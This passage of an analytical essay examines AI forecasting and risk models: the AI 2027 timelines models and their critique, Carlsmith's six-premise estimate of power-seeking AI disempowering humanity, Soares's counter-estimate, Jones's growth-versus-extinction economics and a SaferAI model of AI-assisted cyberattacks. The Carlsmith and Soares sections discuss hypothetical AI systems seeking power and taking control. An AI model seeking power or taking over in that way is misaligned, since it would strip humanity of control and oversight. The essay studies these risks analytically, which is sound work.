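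The simpler model extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled humans need for various tasks, and an AI's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time. In early 2025 the best public AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, or around 20,000 working hours, which is about 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, his median setting, AI reaches that level in six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three years. Lifland gave each of these cases a 45% chance and gave a slowdown the remaining 10%. The model then adds the effect of AI on AI research, which brings both dates much closer. On median settings, the full model predicted a superhuman coder in September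 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant and in January 2027 if it kept shrinking.

The other model starts when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks. It then adds up the months needed to close the gaps between this test and real work. Lifland's estimates included 18 months for longer tasks, 6 months for working without outside feedback and 5.5 months for gaps he had not thought of.

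Lifland's median was August 2027 from the time-horizon model and December 2028 from the gaps model, but his overall forecast was 2030. Jurkovic and three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave overall forecasts later than their model results. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch gave the general reason that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a framework. The written forecast explains these adjustments in less detail than the models, mentioning little beyond geopolitics and the wider economy.

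### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models but left out the overall forecasts because the forecasters had given so little information about them.

Much of the critique concerns the shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then all of them together, however many there are, take

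4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity around the end of 2028 from any starting point. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic had put no uncertainty on the 10%. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three free parameters. Both fitted well, but one reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of only a few months at that date.

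titotal ran the model backwards as well, and found that it implied AI tools had slowed researchers down in 2022. This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant the speedup from AI to rise from 1.1 times in 2025 to 8.5 times at the superhuman coder, and to be 1.87 halfway. Because of an error in how the code drew the line between these points, it was 3.06. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later.

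The AI Futures Project published a full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, the corrections moved the time-horizon model's forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group also admitted that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted trend had not come from the model, and that the code behind the graph had its own bug.

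The group kept the accelerating curve, and Lifland now thinks that 45% was too low. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upward at some point. This is a fair argument that the bend will come, but it does little to establish when, and the date depends on the timing. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview about AI 2027, Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the two biggest limitations of the method.

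titotal also objected to people "basing life decisions" on such models. Lifland replied that they can't avoid decisions that depend on the date. Somebody choosing whether to go to law school bets on it either way. Ignoring advanced AI as too speculative amounts to assuming that it is far off, and avoiding costly commitments because the future is uncertain amounts to assuming that it could be close. He and titotal both recommend plans that work under great uncertainty, but titotal thinks a weak model makes people overconfident, while Lifland thinks that judgment plus a weak model is better than judgment alone.

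### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one in three stages.

The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still extends METR's trend, but over effective compute instead of over time, so progress can slow when money, chips or researchers run short and speed up when AI does part of the research. The second stage adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends when AI matches the best human researcher at it.

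In the last stage AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The pace depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is b. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, about the value in the April model, ten doublings take a little over three years. If b is 1.2, the new model's median when only taste improves, they take 26 years. b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. Growing compute and better coding also help, so the full model is faster than this comparison suggests.

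With Lifland's settings, the new model forecast a superhuman coder up to five years later than before. The delay came more from changes to the model, such as allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, than from new evidence about AI.

Lifland still moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. But he expected a faster takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, than the model did. He raised the chance that it takes less than three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the economy in general. By January 2026 he expected the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the model did and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything a year and a half earlier, so readers could not have inferred his view of the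 second milestone from his view of the first.

Kokotajlo's intuition also clashed with the model, and he mostly went with the model's results. He felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and he had learned to trust such intuitions, but he thought this one was probably wrong. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) would not arrive by 2050. He did not trust the model much on timelines, and trusted it even less on takeoff, but there was no single method he trusted more.

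### Judgment inside the settings

Kokotajlo's small adjustment is hard to interpret because a forecaster's judgment affects the model's settings as well as the final adjustment. The same equations put the arrival of the Automated Coder in late 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and in late 2030 with Lifland's. A forecaster who kept changing the settings until the result felt right would have no adjustment to make, but the model would have added nothing to the forecast.

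The group tried to prevent this by choosing settings without looking at what they implied. Lifland told AXRP that he set the shape of the accelerating curve by estimating how much harder it is to go from, for example, 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, then fitting the curve to his estimates. He also gave some weight to matching past data.

This precaution is useful but imperfect. These forecasters have thought about dates for years, and they know roughly which direction each setting moves the result. Lifland has conceded that he probably tuned settings toward his existing beliefs to some extent. In the latest round, he looked at a simplified model's results before choosing some of his numbers. The best sign that the precaution worked is that the results have surprised the people who chose the settings, including Kokotajlo.

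### Which number the newspapers used

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast of doom. The group wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's result on median settings. It added that these newspapers had presented the default result on its website as Kokotajlo's view, although that result used Lifland's settings, and that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc had implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

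The mix-up makes a large difference. Comparing the 2027 in the story's title with the new default run, which reached a superhuman coder around the end of 2031, gives a delay of more than four years, while Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved only from 2028 to December 2030. The group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied making an error.

The AI Futures Project was partly to blame. It put the most likely year in its title and, as it admitted, did not report its medians prominently. It later made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. That fixes the attribution, but visitors still see a model output first and have to look for the overall forecast.

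### Coding speed, revenue and task length

METR's time horizons were becoming harder to use because people disagreed about what length corresponds to an Automated Coder and how sharply the trend bends. In August 2026 the group added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model combines the three methods using weights that each forecaster sets.

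The group gives uplift the most weight, and a simple version fits in one line. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the Automated Coder, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. The result is sensitive to u, today's uplift, for which the evidence is poor. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but respondents may well have overestimated. With U and d unchanged, u = 1.04 gives spring 2030 and u = 4 gives autumn 2027.

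All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. Still, the three estimates are not independent, because he guessed the uplift, revenue and task length himself. He also moved his median a month earlier because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, a pace that would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

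Brendan Halstead, who published his forecasts for the first time in this round, thought his model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80% in his own forecast. For takeoff, he adjusted the model's results with explicit rules. To allow for faster chip production, he capped each simulated takeoff at a length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. He then applied a six-month minimum with 25% probability, in case real research has delays that the equations leave out. Other people can check or change rules like these more easily than a median adjusted by intuition.

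The group's forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Earlier, some of the forecasters had assumed this, but the written material had implied the opposite. The overall forecasts are therefore now conditional projections too, and a reader who expects a slowdown has to adjust them further.

### If the compute estimates are wrong

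A model built on effective compute also needs an estimate of how much compute went into training past systems, and the effect of an error in that estimate depends on how the modelers measured algorithmic efficiency. If they thought a system had used four times as much compute as it really did, and inferred efficiency from what the system could do, their efficiency figure would be four times too low. The two errors would cancel for past systems but not in forecasts. Lifland expects spending on compute to slow within a few years unless AI automates a lot of work, so a model that credits too much past progress to compute will show too sharp a slowdown and dates that are too late. But if the modelers measured efficiency separately and multiplied it by the inflated compute figure, they would think AI was further along than it is, and their dates would be too early.

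The AI Futures Project now doubts that effective compute, a single number for training compute, still describes a model's ability well. Partly for that reason, its website now shows an index of benchmark scores by default, though its August version still uses effective compute internally.

### Did the adjustments help?

The table shows each forecaster's model output beside their overall forecast. The April 2025 rows are for the superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. Dates are medians.

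| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Model output | Overall forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 and December 2028 | 2030 | Missing factors, possible errors in the model |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 in both models | 2028 | Factors outside the models |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | 2033 | Factors outside the model |
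| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes, data shortages |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% | Automation of chip production and the economy |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Same median, wider range | Trusted the model over his intuition |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Model median | One month earlier | Pace of events compared with AI 2027 |
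| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Model median | Later | Unknown mistakes, data shortages |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Model too confident, unknown factors |

Lifland thinks his 2025 adjustment was a good one. He wrote in December that 2030 looked more right than the model's December 2028, and the group claimed in its reply to titotal that leaning later "has been right thus far". Some evidence besides his own opinion supports this. He had suspected that the models contained undiscovered mistakes, and they did. Correcting them moved the time-horizon model's forecast to November 2029, close to his intuitive estimate.

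By the same standard, the December adjustment looks worse. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the date he had rejected as too early three months before. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. New AI systems had stayed on the fast trend in METR's data, and the coding ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

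Both verdicts compare a forecast with a later opinion, usually the same person's. Neither milestone had arrived when the group published its August forecasts, so nobody can say yet which numbers were closer. The opinions have also moved much further than any of the adjustments. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 that November. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The models caused some of these changes. Lifland lowered his median to 2032 in late 2024 partly because an early version gave earlier dates than he expected, and raised it to 2035 a year later because the next version gave later dates. An overall forecast that changes in response to the model is a weak check on it.

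The December adjustment can at least be tested clearly. Lifland's mid-2032 forecast will have been more accurate than his model's late 2030 only if the Automated Coder arrives after about September 2031.

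## Risk estimates that their authors revise by judgment

A 5% chance of catastrophe is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening, so no single event can test such an estimate in the way that the Automated Coder's arrival would test Lifland's forecast. Readers can examine only the reasoning and the inputs, and the people who chose the inputs have sometimes rejected the resulting estimate.

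### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that makes plans and understands how power would help carry them out. He split the event into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures between two variations, which move the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

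| Premise, by 2070 | 10 points lower | Carlsmith | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible and affordable to build | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
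| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Ten points is a small change for guesses like these. Carlsmith found premise 3 hard to think about, and he put premise 5 at 40% partly because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the end of human control. Yet the total in the last column is more than six times the total in the first. His own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

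Carlsmith also ran a simple Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the probabilities at random from ranges, and got a narrower spread. When each premise varies separately, a high draw on one tends to offset a low draw on another. But someone who is too optimistic about premise 3 is probably too optimistic about premise 4 as well, so real errors offset each other less often. Carlsmith warned that the sampling missed some correlations of this sort.

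Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". He had already tried to allow for two other concerns when choosing the probabilities for the premises. He thought that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. A reader who lowers the 5% for the same reasons counts them twice.

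### Why 5% became more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that put the risk above 10%. He left the six original probabilities in place, so readers can't tell which of them he would change.

Joe Carlsmith explained his revision in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had put the total risk at 5%, and the chance that AI able to outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion would exist by 2070 at 65%. The risk once such AI exists is then 5/65, or about 8%, so he would have to face it feeling 92% sure that humanity would be fine. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that. He didn't believe the combined result, although he had believed each step enough to publish it.

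The essay's rule is that if someone's estimate is 5% today and they think it will more likely than not be 10% or higher later, they should raise it now, because the average of their expected future estimates is already above 5%. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought there was less than a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double, but it doubled soon after publication. His simpler explanation for the change is "I was just wrong," though he allows that new evidence may justify part of it.

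The weak point in Carlsmith's reasoning is that he trusts the fear he expects to feel in the future. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. Carlsmith agrees that this is a judgment call. He trusts his future self because he will have seen the AI by then.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

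Some critics thought the method was at fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 1.6% for all six. By those estimates, Trump should have had a 25% chance of winning after he had done four of them, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

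Yudkowsky's main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably judged the late stages with his original picture of Trump in mind, when he should have imagined a candidate who had just got through all the early ones. People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* estimates that matching the market's figure required about 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other. With enough steps, reluctance to give high probabilities can make anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

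Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether, which goes further than his argument supports. The multiplication is exact if each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps and if the event can't happen without them. A forecaster can check the second requirement one step at a time, and where it fails, add the missing route:

P(catastrophe) = P(step) × P(catastrophe if step) + P(no step) × P(catastrophe if no step)

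Carlsmith's premise 2 fails the check, because somebody might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives. But even if the risk were just as high in that case, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%, which is within the point or two he adds. Premise 3 could matter more. His figures imply a 31% chance that such AI and the incentives exist but safety is not much harder to achieve. Each 10% of risk in those futures, from developers who could have built safe systems but made mistakes, would add another three points to the total.

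Listing routes to an outcome can bias an estimate upward, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one happens, and a worried forecaster can keep raising that figure by thinking of more routes.

Carlsmith tried to test for the bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he admitted that the test was weak because he had grown used to the six-premise version by then. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. Like Carlsmith, Soares did not quite believe his own result. He thought even 77% was too low, partly because he had not allowed properly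 for the multiple-stage fallacy.

The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares and Carlsmith used the same steps, and Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's because his first probability is 1.3 times as high, his second 2.7 times and his third almost 5 times. They differ on the third mainly because they disagree about what AI could do. Soares expects that a clever enough AI could build devastating nanotechnology by thinking and hiring a few people, while Carlsmith finds it harder to describe how a takeover would happen without such technology. The chain of premises is useful here because it shows where they disagree, whatever one thinks of the final estimate.

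Estimating the risk directly, instead of step by step, doesn't reduce disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers from AI systems with those of 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the risk directly. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

### How much risk is growth worth?

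Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took the risk as given and asked how much of it people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), people choose how many years to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g = 10% and brings a δ = 1% chance of killing everyone. The best time to stop is when

u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g / δ

Here u(c) is the utility a person gets from consuming c in a year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

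How rich that is depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), the left side rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or 55, to raise the left side from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When γ is 2, the left side is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

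The yearly risk δ matters as much as γ. Doubling δ from 1% to 2% lowers the right side to 5, below today's value of life, so the best choice under log utility changes from continuing for 40 years to never starting. Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up".

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth taking for each prize.

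| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth, while longer lives are worth much more. Using an AI that might kill people but would also cure cancer trades one risk of death for another, and extra wealth can't make up for a risk of death in the same way.

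Jones doesn't endorse any of these numbers as a guide to action. He writes that the paper isn't meant to settle whether to shut AI down, and he finds it "unappealing" that log utility justifies any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He stands by the finding that the curvature of utility and health matter a great deal. But without log utility, the cutoffs still fall between 1.9% and 29%, and the high ones depend on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

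Jones was more willing to draw a practical conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP, a figure that Jones called "stunning", according to DT Next, an Indian newspaper. His main claim is only that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he tried, even for people who care nothing about future generations. This claim works like one of Karnofsky's bounds, and it also has limits. If the risk is a fifth of his central guess of 1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective against it, the best amount to spend is zero.

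### Modeling AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a model of AI misuse in this field can at least start from real events. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, including phishing, espionage and ransomware. The work came mainly from SaferAI, an organization that studies how to manage AI risk. For each attack, the model multiplies four factors:

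expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack, such as getting into a network or gaining control of more machines. The team first estimated every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The data were patchy, because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet.

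Next, the team asked experts how AI would change the factors. It told each expert to suppose that an AI can solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. The expert then gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. This was slow, and a single scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, took 50 estimates from each expert. The team approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, it used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds.

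A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates, drawing all the factors in each run from the same expert. If an expert was pessimistic about several factors, those estimates stayed together, which preserved some of the correlation that Carlsmith's sampling had missed.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. The size of the increase depends heavily on whether the experts estimating it are human or simulated. In the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together magnifies such differences, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower. In some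 cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They say the results are not forecasts but can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. This is reasonable when errors affect both sides of a comparison equally. If the team's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs is off by half, the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it stays the same.

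Other errors do distort the comparisons. In the scenarios on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts gave some reasons for this, such as unreliable tools that mislead skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline had a long tail of very costly attacks, cutting off the tail lowered the average, so part of the reduction came from the method. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though that AI was assumed to be able to solve all the easier ones. A ranking of the nine scenarios is based mostly on these simulated answers, so it is less trustworthy than the advice suggests.

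The human experts' answers are not a reliable standard either. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that expert groups disagree with each other on these topics and that nobody has yet shown estimates from simulated experts to be accurate in absolute terms. Risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate. Cyber experts can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on biological attacks has no such database and must reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

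## Whether it is consistent to publish a result you reject

Murray and colleagues printed damage estimates and advised readers not to rely on the exact figures. Carlsmith left six probabilities in print after he had stopped believing their product. A critic could call this incoherent, because a model's result is only its assumptions worked out. The objection rests on four claims that cannot all be true:

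1. The builder accepts the model's assumptions.
2. The assumptions entail the result.
3. Anyone who accepts some claims, and sees that they entail another, must accept that one too.
4. The builder rejects the result.

The critic concludes that the builder really rejects some assumption. The builder should say which one, then repair the model or withdraw it.

Model builders openly admit claim 4. Claim 2 fails when the code has a bug, as the code for the AI 2027 timelines model did, or when the program doesn't solve the model's equations reliably, which may be true of GATE. Claims 3 and 1 raise harder questions.

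### Forty assumptions, each probably true

Claim 3 seems to be a simple point of logic. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén imagines a scholar who shows an author that the claims in her book jointly imply something controversial. The author can embrace the conclusion or take back a claim, but she can't reasonably stand by every claim and deny that she is committed to the conclusion.

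Yet careful authors do something close to this. In the *preface paradox*, a historian has good grounds for every statement in her long book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. If claim 3 held for belief, she would have to believe that the book is flawless. Suppose she also thinks that any flawless book will win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car. Dellsén points out that she should then expect to be driving one soon.

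She avoids this because small doubts add up. If a model has forty independent assumptions and its builder thinks each is 84% likely to be close enough, the chance that all forty hold is 0.84⁴⁰, or about one in a thousand. Fradkin and Benzell gave the same odds for GATE's 23% growth. A builder can therefore think that each assumption is probably right and the result almost certainly wrong, without being able to say which assumption is wrong.

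The laws of probability still set a limit. If the assumptions entail the result, then

P(result) ≥ P(all the assumptions hold)

A modeler who gives a result one chance in a thousand can't give the model's assumptions, taken together, a better chance than that. If there are four independent assumptions, at least one must be no more than 18% likely, and a critic can fairly ask which. If there is only one, as in the 1960 population equation, rejecting the result means rejecting the assumption. Asking which assumption is doubtful becomes less reasonable as models grow, which unfortunately makes complicated models easier to excuse.

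Even the builder of a large model can usually tell which assumptions are most likely to be wrong. If two independent assumptions, one 90% likely to be true and the other 60%, together entail a result that turns out to be false, their probabilities drop to 78% and 13%. The assumption that was already weaker is therefore much more likely to be the wrong one.

### Accepting an assumption without believing it

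Claim 1 depends on what "accepts" means. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of treating it as given when deciding what to do or think in some context. A defense attorney accepts that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, whether or not she believes it, but may not accept it when deciding whether to take the case. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that accepting something without believing it can be reasonable and differs from mere pretense. Modelers do this constantly. For example, Epoch AI's modelers can ask what an all-knowing planner of the world economy would do without believing that such a planner exists.

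This only partly answers the charge of inconsistency, because Cohen also held that someone who accepts a claim, unlike someone who believes it, must accept whatever they can see follows from it. Within the modeling exercise, GATE's builders therefore have to accept 23% growth along with everything else the equations imply. Outside it, they haven't accepted the model's assumptions, so they are free to reject the 23%, but they also can't yet rely on the results they like.

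For the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing what it implies about observable things and committing oneself to working with it. An economist could therefore accept a model with an unobservable planner without believing the planner exists. But statistical offices measure the growth of world output, so someone who rejects a model's growth figure doesn't fully accept the model in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* allows for partial acceptance, in which a scientist believes most of what a theory implies about observable things and keeps it as a framework for research. GATE's builders could claim some of this, though the model's first simulated years already look unlike the real ones.

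Another reply comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who holds that people should judge a model by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab is useless for studying how currents will change, but it can still give a rough estimate of warming. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. Similarly, a modeler can reject a model as a forecast for 2027 and keep it for learning which inputs matter most. The purpose has to be specific, though, because it's hard to see how any model could fail if its purpose is only "insight".

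Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose works only if the reader shares that purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this standard can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Her example comes from research on microbes, but a public website with adjustable settings has the same problem. Its builders may intend it for exploration, while a visitor may use it to decide when to retire.

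In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) argue that a scientist may properly publish a main result without believing it. They use the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg to show that successful science has broken the supposed rule against doing so. *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe* describes Will Fleisher's narrower view, which allows disbelief in claims meant to promote debate, but not in claims meant to add to the common stock of evidence.

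Modelers offer a headline number for debate, but after publication readers tend to take it as evidence, which crosses Fleisher's line. Modelers who don't believe their number can mostly solve this problem by saying so plainly next to it. Readers can then decide how to use the number, whereas hiding the doubt would withhold evidence from them.

### Results that show where a model fails

A builder can also reject a result because it lies outside the range where the model's assumptions hold. Roodman interpreted the infinities in his model's output this way. The explanation is more convincing if the builder marked the range beforehand, since otherwise the builder can excuse any failure as "outside the range". *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes real-time forecasting systems that show a "purple light" when conditions are new to the model, to warn users not to interpret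 the output as usual.

They also explain why the range can be short. In a chaotic system like the weather, a small error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters handle this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. A small error in the equations can also ruin the forecast, which Thompson calls the *hawkmoth effect*, and varying the starting points doesn't help because every run contains the error. Growth models need not be chaotic, but a spread of Monte Carlo results also fails to reflect errors in the equations.

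Publishing a result you reject is consistent if you are making a *reductio*, in which you adopt assumptions for the sake of argument, derive something absurd and conclude that at least one assumption is false. Jones came close to this when he found that log utility would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. His argument casts doubt on log utility in particular, because a slightly more curved utility function removes the result. But someone who uses a model this way can't also rely on the rejected assumption to support a claim about the world.

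### Statements about the model and about the world

Thompson and Smith use *model-land* for the imaginary world in which researchers test simulations against other simulations and know every imperfection exactly. They recommend distinguishing a real quantity from the model quantity of the same name. "Growth in GATE is 23% in 2027" and "the world economy will not grow by 23% in 2027" are about different quantities, so a person can consistently assert both. They contradict each other only if someone treats the first as a forecast, which Thompson and Smith say amounts to an unstated judgment that the model's structure is perfect.

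They offer two ways out of model-land. For "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can judge how far to trust a model by comparing hundreds of its predictions with what happened. Their work on heatwaves in Pakistan found that forecasts were reliable several days ahead, which gave charities time to act. A weather model can also produce a forecast for this date next year, but that forecast is worse than using past temperatures for the date. For "climate-like" tasks, where the answer arrives long after the model is obsolete, the only way out is expert judgment about how the model relates to reality, with a clear statement of its known limits.

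Most disputed AI forecasts resemble climate forecasts. On this account, a modeler who publishes a number and says how much to distrust it is doing the job properly.

Dorman (2023), in *Escape from Muddle Land*, calls Thompson's later book on the subject "mostly vacuous" and accuses it of a fashionable subjectivism, in which each person's ideas are true only for that person. This criticism fits the 2019 paper poorly, because the paper puts tests against real outcomes first wherever they are possible. It is stronger for climate-like tasks, where the paper leaves the final decision to experts and an outsider has few ways to tell good judgment from confident opinion.

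### Keeping the lesson and dropping the number

If a model's numerical results describe only the model, so do its qualitative lessons. "AI speeds up growth well before it can do everything" is a statement about GATE until somebody argues that it also holds in the world. Modelers who reject a number often want to keep a lesson like this, although both come from the same equations.

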